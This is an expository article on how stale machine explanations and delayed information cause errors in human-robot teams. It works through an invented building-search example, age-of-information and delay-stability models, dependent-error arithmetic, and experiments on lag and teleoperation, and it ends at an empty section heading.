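# Stale explanations and error propagation in human-machine teams

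## What makes an explanation stale, and how errors can follow

In a human-machine team, people work with machines that carry out part of the task on their own, such as search robots, autopilots or software agents. The person who supervises, directs or works alongside such a machine is its operator. Operators rarely see everything the machine does, so designers have it send explanations, which are messages about what it is doing, what it will do, or why. An explanation is stale if it was true when the machine produced it but is no longer true when the operator acts on it. An operator who relies on a stale explanation can make a mistake that leads to further mistakes.

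In an invented example, two robots and one operator search a damaged building. At the start, robot A sends the message "clearing the east corridor", and the operator reads it ten seconds later. One minute in, robot A comes to a blocked doorway, and its planner, the software that picks the next task, switches it to the west corridor. Robot A is now out of radio range, so the operator gets no update and the map at the base station still shows it in the east. At two minutes, the operator sends robot B west to cover the area that robot A appears to be leaving free. The two robots search the same rooms and get in each other's way. The operator expected the east corridor to take four minutes, so when it still shows as unsearched at six, the operator concludes that robot A has broken down.

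Nothing malfunctioned in this case, and nobody was careless. Engineers build search robots to carry on without contact. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes the robots that Team MARBLE entered in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects. When those robots cannot reach their human supervisor, they "persist and continue to execute the mission". In the 60-minute final run, the supervisor stepped in only five times. This independence makes the robots useful underground, but it also means that a plan can change without the base station receiving an update.

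### Age, latency and staleness

Communications engineers have a measure for how old a person's information is. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it this way: if the freshest update that someone has received by time t carries the timestamp u(t), the age of their information is

Δ(t) = t − u(t).

The age of information is the time elapsed since the moment it describes. Age grows until a newer update arrives, then drops to that update's age and starts growing again. Redrawing the same message on a screen every second does not reduce its age.

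Latency is the delay between an event and the arrival of a message about it to the operator. The information's age keeps growing after the message arrives. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction. In the robot case, the latency was ten seconds, but the information was 120 seconds old when the operator sent robot B west. A faster radio would have reduced that age by at most ten seconds.

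Old information is not always stale, though. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) logged search missions in which one operator worked with three or four robots. In one mission, a robot detected a mannequin, standing in for a survivor, 43 seconds into the run. The operator opened the report more than ten minutes later, and it was still correct because the mannequin had not moved. Robot A's message, however, became false after one minute. *Information Latency* (2026) points to a measure of this difference, the "age of incorrect information", which is how long a receiver's belief has been wrong. At the two-minute mark, the operator's belief about robot A was two minutes old and had been wrong for one minute.

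### Three sources of staleness

An explanation can be stale from the start if it relies on old data. Suppose robot A had reported that the east corridor was open, using a map from before a ceiling fell. Even seconds after the robot made the report, its content would be perhaps an hour old. This case fits the definition awkwardly because the report was already false when the robot made it. It still makes sense to count it as stale, because the measurement behind it was once correct and a newer one would have prevented the error.

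Time also passes while a system produces a message and while the message waits for someone to read it. The wait for a person's attention can easily be the longer delay. Robinson and colleagues ran twelve half-hour missions with two expert operators. When operators could also direct the robots, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at an image after a robot detected an object, and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit the report for a score. When they could only watch and confirm finds, the averages were 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds. These figures suggest that directing robots and reading their reports compete for the same person's time. They don't show how fast the operators could have been, because nobody had told them to keep these times short. Sending more messages may not help, because a source that sends as fast as it can may leave the receiver with a backlog of old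 messages, as Yates and colleagues note.

Robot A's message went stale for a different reason. The data were good and the delivery was quick, but the system changed its intention after sending the message. "Intention" here means only the task the planner has currently selected, and some planners select again very often. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) write in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* that the subtask their game-playing agent announces is its choice at that moment and not a commitment about the next.

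People also give machines stale explanations. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) followed a team whose written goals and specifications often stayed the same while the thinking behind the work changed. The team's AI agents consulted those documents first, so they could be working from an outdated account of what the team intended.

Robot A had good reason to leave a blocked doorway, and changing the plan is usually not the error. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods write that partners often have sensible reasons to abandon a shared task. They say coordination breaks down when one partner does so without signaling it and the others carry on as if the agreement still held.

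Several other problems look like staleness but need different treatment. For example, if a software bug had made robot A announce "east" after its planner had selected "west", the message would have been false from the start, and faster delivery or fresher data would not have helped.

An accurate account of a past action does not go stale. "I left the east corridor because the doorway was blocked" will be as true next week as it is today, although an operator can still go wrong by taking it to describe the present. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "explainability" for such backward-looking accounts and "display transparency" for real-time information about what a system is doing. Robot A's message falls under display transparency. In everyday use, and in much of the research on machines that announce their tasks, both count as explanations.

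Designers also sometimes delay an explanation on purpose, so that people form their own judgement before reading the machine's. This doesn't reduce accuracy in a task where nothing moves, such as reading an X-ray, but in a moving search it would make the explanation older, as any other delay would.

### What the operator keeps

A stale message does its damage through what the operator comes to believe, and human-factors researchers sort those beliefs by how long they last.

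A mental model is the operator's lasting set of beliefs about how a system works and when it fails, for example, that these robots turn back at blocked doorways or get stuck on steep ramps. It can be wrong even when no message is stale. One operator interviewed by Robinson and colleagues had expected the robots' chosen paths to leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it easily. The rules of that run barred operators from intervening; an operator who could intervene might have redirected robots that were doing well. A mental model can also go out of date as a whole when learning changes what the system can do.

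Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening now, what it means and what will happen next. Robot A's message made the operator wrong about all three. The operator thought the robot was somewhere it wasn't, assumed the west was free, and expected the east to be finished by the fourth minute. The National Academies committee believes that under time pressure people decide mainly on real-time information, while explanations of reasoning mostly improve their mental models for later. If that is right, a stale status message is the more urgent danger during a mission, and an outdated explanation of the system's reasoning would cause harm more slowly.

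Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator relies on a system and how reliable the system is. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe "temporal specificity", the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a system's capability and not just its long-run record. The idea also applies to messages, since an operator could be right that robot A's reports are generally accurate and still be wrong to rely on one that is two minutes old.

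By the time the operator sends robot B west, the message may be gone from the screen and from memory, but the operator still believes that robot A has the east corridor. The operator treats this as a fact about where robot A is, rather than a claim that a machine made two minutes ago. The belief has no timestamp, so nothing about it prompts a check. Deleting or correcting the original message doesn't change the belief unless the correction also reaches the operator.

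Klein and his co-authors retell an aviation case that follows this pattern, involving only people. An airline dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas to Miami, rerouted it, got approval from the first air traffic control centre, and turned to the roughly thirty other aircraft he was handling. The next centre rejected the new route and put the flight back on the old one. The captain agreed, assuming that this centre knew about the weather. The dispatcher could have told the centre why the reroute mattered, but he still believed the question was settled. The aircraft circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through the front to land.

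### From one error to the next

Error accumulation is a growing total of errors, whether or not they are related. Error propagation is the narrower case in which an earlier error makes a later one more likely or more severe.

The total number of errors is a poor guide to whether one error leads to another. Suppose an operator makes ten decisions, each with a 10% chance of error, for an average of one error. If an error raised the chance of a mistake in the next decision to 30%, the average would rise only to about 1.2, a difference that would be hard to notice in a small study. To detect propagation, a researcher has to look at the order of the errors. Even the order can mislead, because a bad radio link might cause two errors in a row without the first having any effect on the second.

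In the robot case, the first error was sending robot B west, which can lead to later errors in three ways.

One way a stale explanation can lead to further errors is by causing physical changes that a later correction doesn't undo. By the sixth minute, robot B is deep in the west corridor, and both robots have spent battery and time on the same rooms. Even if the operator learns the whole truth then, robot B still has to drive back, and there is less time to carry out the operator's next decision and less room for another mistake. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* lists losses like these, including "redirection overhead", the effort wasted in going the wrong way before everyone has heard about a change of direction. Some actions, such as a surgeon's cut, can't be undone at all.

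Errors can also come from the false belief, which the operator still holds. An operator who believes that robot A is still in the east corridor, when it has in fact left, would naturally suspect a breakdown on finding the corridor unsearched. Klein and his co-authors describe how such a belief persists. One person assumes that a partner knows something, but the partner doesn't know it and doesn't know to ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation and goes on to build "a cascading set of incorrect inferences", explaining away each surprise with a more elaborate story. Robot A's radio silence works in the same way, because the operator takes it to mean that nothing has changed.

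They give another example, from a flight simulator, in which the crew again blamed the equipment. Researchers had simulated a fuel leak in one wing, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain, knowing that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer was working hard to keep the wings level, but he was managing and thought the others already knew about the leak, so he said no. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. These incidents were selected as illustrations, so they show that errors can happen this way but not how often they do.

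Finally, a stale explanation can lead to errors by affecting trust and communication. Suppose that at seven minutes robot A comes back into radio range and sends "west corridor clear". The message is true, but the operator has just concluded that robot A is broken, so they ignore it and let robot B finish searching the west. The operator has gone from relying on robot A too much to relying on it too little, even though the robot's reliability has not changed.

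Lee and See cite research on managers in which a mismatch between stated intentions and actions particularly harmed trust, and they expect something similar with machines. A participant in Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment noticed the agent announcing one task and then doing another, and began to watch its actions instead of its messages. That seems reasonable and might well prevent errors, but distrust can also cause them. An operator told Robinson and colleagues about an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the robots' autonomy, took manual control, and rolled the robots and damaged hardware. This is one person's recollection and doesn't involve a stale message, so it supports only the claim that lost confidence can lead to new errors.

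The routes also differ in what it takes to undo their effects. If the radio link recovers and the map shows both robots' true positions, the false belief can be corrected immediately, but robot B's lost minutes cannot be recovered. Whether the operator relies on robot A's next message probably depends on learning why the last one was wrong, because the map looks the same whether a robot has changed its plan or misreports its position.

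## What mathematical models of delay predict

Each step in the robot example can be modeled with simple mathematics: a message lasts longer than the plan it describes, an operator makes corrections using old information, messages queue for attention, and one error makes another more likely. The models below show what follows from their assumptions, not what operators do. Some of their results are hard to guess without doing the arithmetic.

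### How long an explanation stays true

Suppose a system changes its intention at a constant average rate r, and a change is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one happened. Divide the a seconds since the system described its intention into n short slices. The chance of no change in any one slice is about 1 − ra/n, so the chance of no change in all of them is (1 − ra/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

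P(still true) = exp(−ra).

Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* derives the same formula for stored copies of web pages, which go out of date when the originals change. An operator's belief about what a robot is doing goes out of date in the same way when the robot starts doing something else.

If a system changes its intention every five seconds on average, the rate of change r is 0.2 per second, and a three-second-old explanation still holds with probability exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. For a 90% chance that it still holds, the explanation can be only about half a second old, which leaves the operator hardly any time to read it. If the system changes its intention every ten minutes on average, the operator has about a minute before the probability falls below 90%.

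An explanation that depends on several facts goes stale sooner, because the rates at which the facts change add up. "I am going west because the east door is blocked and robot B is charging" contains three claims. If each changes independently every 15 seconds on average, the explanation goes stale after an average of five seconds.

More frequent updates keep the operator's information correct more of the time, but latency limits the gain. If the information changes every five seconds on average and is updated exactly every five seconds, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas give a copy that is correct 63% of the time. Updating every second raises this to 91%. Both figures assume instant delivery. A latency of two seconds multiplies them by exp(−0.4), or 0.67, so the operator's copy could be correct at most 67% of the time, however frequent the updates.

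An operator with several robots must also decide how often to check each one. Checking robots in proportion to how often their plans change can leave the operator wrong more often than checking them all equally. Suppose one robot changes its plan nine times a minute and another once a minute, and the operator can make ten checks a minute. Dividing the checks nine to one keeps the operator right about each robot 63% of the time. Dividing them equally gives 46% for the busy robot and 91% for the steady one, an average of 69%, because the busy robot's plan changes so often that extra checks on it add little accuracy. This comparison assumes that being wrong about either robot does equal harm.

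The model's weakest assumption is that changes occur at a constant rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that this assumption described changes to real web pages well, using data from 270 sites over four months, but a robot's tasks may have typical lengths. If every task lasts exactly five seconds and the robot announces each one as it starts, a three-second-old announcement is certain to still be true. If the robot instead reports at random moments during its tasks, a three-second-old report is still true with probability 0.4. The average time between changes is five seconds in both cases, as it is in the constant-rate example. The formula also ignores the chance that a system returns to its earlier plan. For a system that only switches between two tasks, including this chance raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.65.

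Age is also a poor guide to how uncertain information is when a system chooses when to report. Yates and colleagues note that the uncertainty in old information depends on age alone only under certain conditions, including that the timing of updates is independent of what the source is doing. A robot that reports every change of plan breaks that condition. While its radio works, silence means that the plan hasn't changed, so a ten-minute-old message is as reliable as a new one. This no longer holds once the robot may be out of range, as robot A was.

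How fresh an explanation needs to be also depends on the task. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) lets designers set this requirement separately for each use of a piece of information. The requirement can be loose where the information changes slowly or the task tolerates old data. When information is too old for a task, the paper's simulation first refreshes anything out of date that the update relies on, then updates the information, and then runs the task. Keeping information fresh therefore takes other people's and machines' time, which exp(−ra) leaves out.

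### How correcting an error can enlarge it

The survival formula treats an explanation as either true or false. Many reports contain a quantity, such as "I am one metre right of the planned line", and an operator who acts on an old figure may push the robot too far the other way. A standard equation for this is

x(n+1) = x(n) − k x(n−d).

Here x(n) is the error at step n, k is the strength of the correction, and d is the delay in steps. At each step, the operator corrects by a fraction k of the error from d steps earlier. The model assumes that k and d are constant, that nothing else disturbs the robot, and that the operator does not account for corrections already sent.

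With current information and k = 0.8, an error of 1 becomes 0.2 and then 0.04. The table compares this with the case where the information is two steps old and the error has been 1 for at least two steps.

| Step | k = 0.8, no delay | k = 0.8, two-step delay | k = 0.5, two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.008 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.002 | −1.56 | −0.75 |
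| 5 | under 0.001 | −1.08 | −0.75 |
| 6 | under 0.001 | 0.04 | −0.5 |
| 7 | under 0.001 | 1.29 | −0.13 |
| 8 | under 0.001 | 2.15 | 0.25 |

In the middle column, the first correction was about right, but the operator doesn't see its effect for two more steps, so makes the same correction twice more. Three corrections of 0.8 add up to 2.4, which takes the error from 1 to −1.4. The operator then starts correcting in the other direction, also too late, and the swings grow, reaching −3.2 at step 13.

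With k = 0.5 the error also overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last: −0.75, then 0.56, then −0.41. The boundary between swings that grow and swings that die away is at

k = 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

When each step corrects the current error by a fixed multiple of the error from some steps earlier, the error dies away if and only if that multiple is above zero and below a limit set by the delay. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten. This result goes back to Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, published in a population biology journal. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, restates it and proves a version for two dimensions.

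The formula is derived from a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, x(n) = cos(ωn), where ω is the angle the swing moves through in one step. The change from one step to the next has amplitude 2sin(ω/2), and it is in phase with the delayed correction only if ω = π/(2d+1). Setting k equal to 2sin(ω/2) then gives the limit above, written with a sine instead of a cosine. A full swing at the limit takes 4d + 2 steps, or ten steps when the delay is two.

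The operator makes d + 1 corrections before seeing any effect from the first. At the limit, these corrections add up to about 1.6 to 2 times the original error, whatever the delay. An operator with old information can therefore make small corrections often, but can safely make large ones only occasionally.

Keeping k under the limit only guarantees that the error eventually dies away. To avoid any overshoot with a two-step delay, k must be no more than 4/27, or about 0.15. At that strength, the operator needs seven steps to bring the error below 0.2. An operator with current information and k = 0.8 reaches 0.2 in one step.

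Matsunaga's two-dimensional version covers corrections that point slightly the wrong way, as might happen when an operator steers using a camera mounted at an angle. A 30-degree misalignment lowers the limit by 13% with no delay (from 2 to 1.73) and by about a third with a two-step delay (from 0.62 to 0.42). An operator who can cope with either a bad camera angle or a delay may therefore still lose control when faced with both.

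The equation has some basis in measurements of people. Duane McRuer, who studied how people steer machines by hand, proposed the crossover model. Jackson's *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* summarizes it as treating the operator and machine together as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. The gain corresponds to k, the integration to the way corrections add up, and the delay to d. The approximation concerns continuous steering and holds only over a limited range of speeds. It is much less clear that it describes someone who reads a sentence and decides where to send a robot.

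### Why more messages can mean older information

If old information causes these problems, the obvious answer is to send messages more often. Suppose messages arrive at random moments and one operator reads every one of them, oldest first. Reading times vary at random too. Let m be the number of messages per second that the operator can read, and u the load, meaning the share of the operator's time that reading takes up. In 2012, Kaul, Yates and Gruteser showed that the average age of information in such a queue is

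average age = (1/m)(1 + 1/u + u²/(1−u)).

They had communication networks in mind, with a transmitter in place of the reader, so applying the result to a person is an analogy.

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the time spent reading the message. The 1/u accounts for the gaps between messages, and it is large when messages are rare. The last term accounts for the queue. It is negligible at light loads and grows without limit as u approaches 1.

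If each message takes two seconds to read on average, the average age is lowest, at about 7 seconds, when the load is 0.53. At that load, one message arrives every 3.8 seconds and the operator is idle almost half the time. Raising the load to 0.9, or one message every 2.2 seconds, increases the average age to about 20 seconds. One message every 18 seconds would keep the operator about as up to date.

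At a load of 0.9, the operator can still keep up on average. But messages sometimes arrive in bursts and some take longer to read, and the operator clears the resulting backlog slowly because only a tenth of their time is spare. A typical message then takes 20 seconds from being sent to being fully read. Reading takes two of those seconds, and for the other 18 the message waits behind older ones, many of which it has already made obsolete.

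Under the survival formula, if a robot changes its plan once a minute on average, a message exactly 7 seconds old would still be true with probability 0.89, and one exactly 20 seconds old with probability 0.72.

Much of the staleness at high load comes from reading every message in order. The next table uses formulas that Yates and colleagues collect for other arrangements, again with two seconds per message. Messages arrive at random in every row except the second.

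| Arrangement | Average age at load 0.53 | Average age at load 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reads every message in order | 7.0 s | 20.4 s |
| The same, with messages sent at regular intervals | 4.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Operator finishes the current message, then reads only the newest | 6.2 s | 5.0 s |
| Operator drops the current message whenever a new one arrives | 5.8 s | 4.2 s |

When the operator skips to the newest message, sending more messages makes the information fresher. (Load in the last two rows counts all messages sent, including those the operator never finishes.) Dropping a half-read message looks best under the assumption that reading times are random and that time already spent on a message brings the operator no nearer to finishing it. If every message instead takes exactly two seconds to read, then at three new messages per reading time, interruptions let the operator finish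 only about 5% of them, and the average age of the information rises to 13 seconds.

The system would do better still by waiting until the operator is free and then sending a fresh message. Yates and colleagues calculate an average age of 4 seconds for this arrangement, or 3 if all messages take equally long to read. The system must be able to tell when the operator is free.

These averages weight all moments equally, but old information does harm only when somebody uses it. *Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) therefore measures age at the moments when a receiver makes a decision. An operator who acts right after reading an update would be using fresher information than average, while one who acts mainly when a robot has stopped sending updates would be using older information.

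The number of robots also matters because they share the operator's attention. Four robots that each average one message every 15 seconds together produce the best load of 0.53. But if each robot sends at random moments, its latest message would be 15 seconds old on average, even if the operator could read it instantly.

### When one error makes the next more likely

None of the models so far links one wrong decision to another. The simplest way to do so is a chain with two states, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was an error. Suppose the chance is 0.05 after a correct step and 0.40 after an error. If p is the long-run share of steps that are errors, then

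p = 0.05(1 − p) + 0.40p,

which gives p = 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. Someone who measured only the error rate after correct steps would expect 5%.

The bigger difference is in how the errors cluster. In a thousand steps, the chain produces about 77 errors in 46 separate runs. A thousand independent steps with a 5% error rate would produce 50 errors in about 48 runs. Runs start about as often in both cases, but they last longer in the chain. The chance that any given three consecutive steps are all errors is 1.2%, 27 times what it would be if the same 77 errors fell at random. The influence of one error fades quickly, with the chance of error falling to 19% two steps later and 12% after three.

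Where a designer should put effort depends on whether single errors or runs of errors do more harm. Halving the chance of a first error, from 0.05 to 0.025, lowers the overall error rate to 4.0%, while halving the chance of a follow-on error, from 0.40 to 0.20, lowers it only to 5.9%. But halving follow-on errors does more to prevent three errors in a row, lowering the chance to 0.24%, compared with 0.64% from halving first errors. If a single mistake does little harm and a run of them is disastrous, helping operators to recover may be worth more than preventing the first mistake.

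The 0.05 and 0.40 are invented for illustration, but safety engineers use very similar arithmetic in THERP, a method developed for nuclear power plants. It calculates the probability of an error after an earlier one as D + (1 − D)b, where b is the ordinary error probability and D is the degree of dependence. D can be 0, 5%, 14.3% (moderate dependence), 50% (high dependence) or 100%. Going from 0.05 to 0.40 corresponds to a D of 37%, between moderate and high.

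*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) notes that the handbook gave no documented basis for these values and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. The paper's first estimates, from students operating a simplified reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in just one or two of them, so the results show little more than that estimation is possible and don't support 37% over any other number.

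A more basic difficulty is that the chain describes a pattern without identifying its cause. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, distinguish three ways in which human errors can be linked. The outcome of one action may determine whether the next is needed, which doesn't arise in the chain because every step takes place regardless. Two errors may share a cause, such as a confusing procedure. Or the first error may change the conditions for the second, for instance by adding stress or using up time. In the chain, only this third kind of link is error propagation.

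A shared cause, such as the bad radio link mentioned earlier, can look much like real propagation in the data. In a hypothetical case, 8% of missions have a bad link, and each decision in them goes wrong with probability 0.61. In all other missions the probability is 0.03. No decision affects another in any mission. Across all missions, the error rate is about 7.6%, and the chance of an error is about 5% after a correct step and about 40% after an error, almost the same as in the chain. Yet catching the first error would not prevent the second. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to look at longer sequences, record the state of the link, or correct some first errors and see whether fewer follow.

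### What operators do that the models leave out

The operator in the correction model corrects an error, sees the same old error again, and corrects it again. Real people often pause instead, which *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* calls "move and wait". In the two-step example, an operator who corrected with k = 0.8 and then waited for the result would bring the error to 0.2, hold it there for two more steps, and then reduce it to 0.04. This is slower than working without a delay, but the error never grows.

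People also adjust how strongly they correct. According to *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction*, McRuer's work suggests that people adapt to different machines in a way that keeps the combined system stable. An equation with a fixed k cannot represent this adaptation. Balancing a stick on a fingertip shows how much the simple equation can miss. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* puts the nervous system's delay in that task at 0.08 to 0.22 seconds, which is long enough to make feedback control unstable, but skilled people still keep the stick up.

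Prediction also helps. An operator who remembers the corrections already sent can estimate where the robot is now, and predictive displays can make part of that estimate for the operator. In the survival model, an operator who knows that a corridor takes four minutes to search won't treat a five-minute-old "searching the corridor" message as current. According to the queue formulas, just skipping old messages removes most of the penalty for sending too many.

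This suggests that the models overstate the trouble an experienced operator has, at least when the operator knows about the delay, and they may understate it when the operator doesn't. Operators can wait for a result only if they know it is still coming, and the operator in the robot example had no reason to think the map was out of date.

Learning to compensate for delay has a similar limit. *The Mechanical Representation of Temporal Delays* reports experiments in which people tracked a target with a delayed cursor. They learned to compensate, but apparently by treating the delay as a mechanical property of the cursor rather than as a shift in time. Someone who has learned to steer a sluggish robot this way may do well while the delay stays the same, but would have little warning that a report was much older than usual.

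## Experiments on delayed information and delayed feedback

The models predict that people who correct errors using old information will do worse, and that those who know about the delay can partly compensate for it. Experimenters can test this by adding a delay to an otherwise easy task. They usually delay a picture or the result of an action, not a machine's explanation of itself.

### Pointing at a target

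In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, MacKenzie and Ware (1993) studied one of the simplest tasks, moving a mouse pointer onto a target and clicking. They made the pointer lag behind the hand by 8.3, 25, 75 or 225 milliseconds. Their screen refreshed 60 times a second, so 8.3 milliseconds was as close as they could get to no lag. Eight people with mouse experience each made 1,152 scored attempts.

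| Lag | Average movement time | Attempts that missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 ms | 911 ms | 3.6% |
| 25 ms | 934 ms | 3.6% |
| 75 ms | 1,059 ms | 4.9% |
| 225 ms | 1,493 ms | 11.3% |

The 25-millisecond lag made hardly any difference. At 225 milliseconds, participants missed about three times as often and took 64% longer. Each attempt took an extra 582 milliseconds, well over twice the added lag, probably because people home in on a target through several small movements and the lag slows each of them.

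If so, lag should cost more when the target is harder to hit. Researchers measure this difficulty in bits, as log₂(A/W + 1), where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. The formula that best fitted the results was

movement time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty,

with times in milliseconds. Each millisecond of lag therefore adds one millisecond per bit. A lag of 225 milliseconds adds about 0.36 seconds for the easiest target in the experiment, which was twice as far away as it was wide. For the hardest, at 64 times its width, it adds about 1.35 seconds. A formula in which lag cost the same for every target fitted the data less well, explaining 90% of the variation instead of 94%.

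Extending the formula to longer lags is risky. MacKenzie and Ware do so once, with a caution, and predict 5.9 seconds for a 7-bit target at a lag of 500 milliseconds, but their formula gives about 5 seconds.

The harm also depends on what the person uses the delayed information for. In *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, Ware and Balakrishnan studied people reaching for objects in a three-dimensional display that tracked both head and hand. Performance depended critically on lag in hand tracking and relatively little on lag in head tracking.

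### Moving, stopping and waiting

When the delay lasts seconds, people change how they work. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block with a simple remote manipulator under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. In later experiments, described in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to, stopping after each movement until its result appeared.

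This makes completion times predictable. Each wait adds roughly the delay plus a reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without delay and needs four waits. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, it would take about 10 + 4 × 3.4, or 24 seconds.

Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tried a mechanical arm that closely followed the operator's arm and hand movements. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a video tape between two recorders. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, with a coarse and a fine version of each task. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay also increased the share of time that people spent on final positioning, which needed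 the most precision. This agrees with the pointing results, although Black tested only three people and judged performance by time alone.

Move-and-wait works in these tasks because nothing else changes while the operator waits, so the block is still where the picture showed it. But a robot that chooses its own tasks may change its plan during the wait, so waiting for a report doesn't guarantee that the report is current.

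A recent experiment looked at what people need in order to wait less. Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, had 24 novices drive a simulated robot across moon-like terrain. The delay was always 2.56 seconds, the shortest possible round trip for a signal between the Earth and the Moon. Each participant drove with four displays:

- the delayed video alone
- the video with a timeline showing when each command would take effect
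- the video with a line showing where the commands already sent should take the robot
- the video with that prediction widened into a cone, to show how far the robot might drift

| Display | Average time | Average number of long pauses | Mental demand (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 199 s | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Timeline | 204 s | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Predicted path | 138 s | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Cone | 185 s | 6.7 | 9.3 |

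Participants finished faster with the predicted path than with any other display. They also took long pauses less often than with the video alone or the timeline. A long pause lasted at least 2.56 seconds, enough time for the result of the last command to appear. The cone made the task feel less demanding but didn't reliably make participants faster.

The most useful result here is that the timeline, which showed exactly when each command would take effect, brought no measurable benefit. Participants with only the video had also practised under the delay, so the comparison is between rough and exact knowledge of it. The extra precision didn't help, apparently because drivers still had to work out for themselves where the robot would end up. One participant managed this without any aid by picturing a "ghost car". Others said their mental predictions failed on difficult ground.

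The study has no condition without a delay, so it can't show how much the delay itself hurt performance. It also didn't score accuracy separately, because cliffs and boundaries kept the robot on its route. Each additional long pause was associated with about four more seconds of driving, but a difficult run could cause both the pauses and the extra time.

### Slower decisions in simulated worlds

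People who supervise robots often give an order and hear about the result much later. Researchers study this kind of decision with simulations, including a widely used one in which the participant plays a fire chief. A spotter plane reports fires, the chief sends out units, and the units report where they are and what they are doing.

In such a task, the units may set off late, they may take a long time to put out the fire, or their reports may arrive late. In each case, the chief sees only that time passes between giving an order and learning the result. If a unit is slow, the fire is still burning and a second unit may help, but if only the report is late, the fire may already be out and the second unit would make a wasted journey. The chief needs more information to tell these cases apart, as did the operator who saw an unsearched corridor on the map and concluded that robot A had broken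 down.

Stock-management tasks raise a similar problem. Participants try to keep a stock at the right level, but their orders take time to have an effect. A common mistake is to ignore orders already on the way. Someone who orders ten crates, sees the shelf still empty and orders ten more will end up with twenty. The operator in the delayed-correction model overshoots in the same way.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, participants ran a simulated system for distributing goods, with several people making decisions and time delays between them. Their combined decisions differed systematically from the best possible ones. The paper explains this with a rule of thumb called anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a reference figure and adjust it, often by the wrong amount. Delay was one of several difficulties, so the experiment doesn't show how much delay contributed to the poor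 decisions.

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) did vary the delay, but its outcome was less clear. Each decision changed the stock and also affected the disturbance that the participant was trying to correct, much as a shop that runs out of goods may also lose customers. Participants did worse when this side effect was stronger, whether it worked for or against them, but the length of its delay had no demonstrable effect. This was an early report from a study still in progress, and the delay applied to the side effect, not to reports about the stock. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) later used a stock-management game that varied both strength and delay over more levels.

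Across this field, people usually do poorly compared with the best strategy, and sometimes compared with simple rules, especially when their decisions have delayed or indirect effects. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants' reasons for their decisions showed that they were aware of what made the task complex, but they couldn't cope with it effectively under either of the two feedback formats. That finding is about complexity in general, but it fits the result for the timeline display, since people can know about a problem and still be unable to calculate how to compensate for it.

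### When the operator responds late

A person's reaction to the machine can also be delayed. In *CARE*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that carries a load while following a person. In their delay tests, the route contained an obstacle that the person could pass but the robot had to go around. The person would normally slow down or wait for the robot, and the experimenters delayed this response by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds.

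The operators in these tests were computer models. Each model switched between walking, slowing, waiting and resuming, partly at random and partly in response to the robot's movement. The team also ran the system on a physical robot with a real person, but only to show that it worked, not to test delay.

Across the tested delays, the share of successful missions changed less than the share in which the robot lost track of the operator or stalled at least once. Delay therefore disrupted the interaction before it affected mission success. The counting method makes this pattern more likely, because a single stall counts even if the robot recovers and completes the mission. Still, a study that recorded only final success would have missed much of the disruption. Real operators might respond to a stall by taking over or by trusting the robot less, which these models could not do.

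### Getting used to a delay

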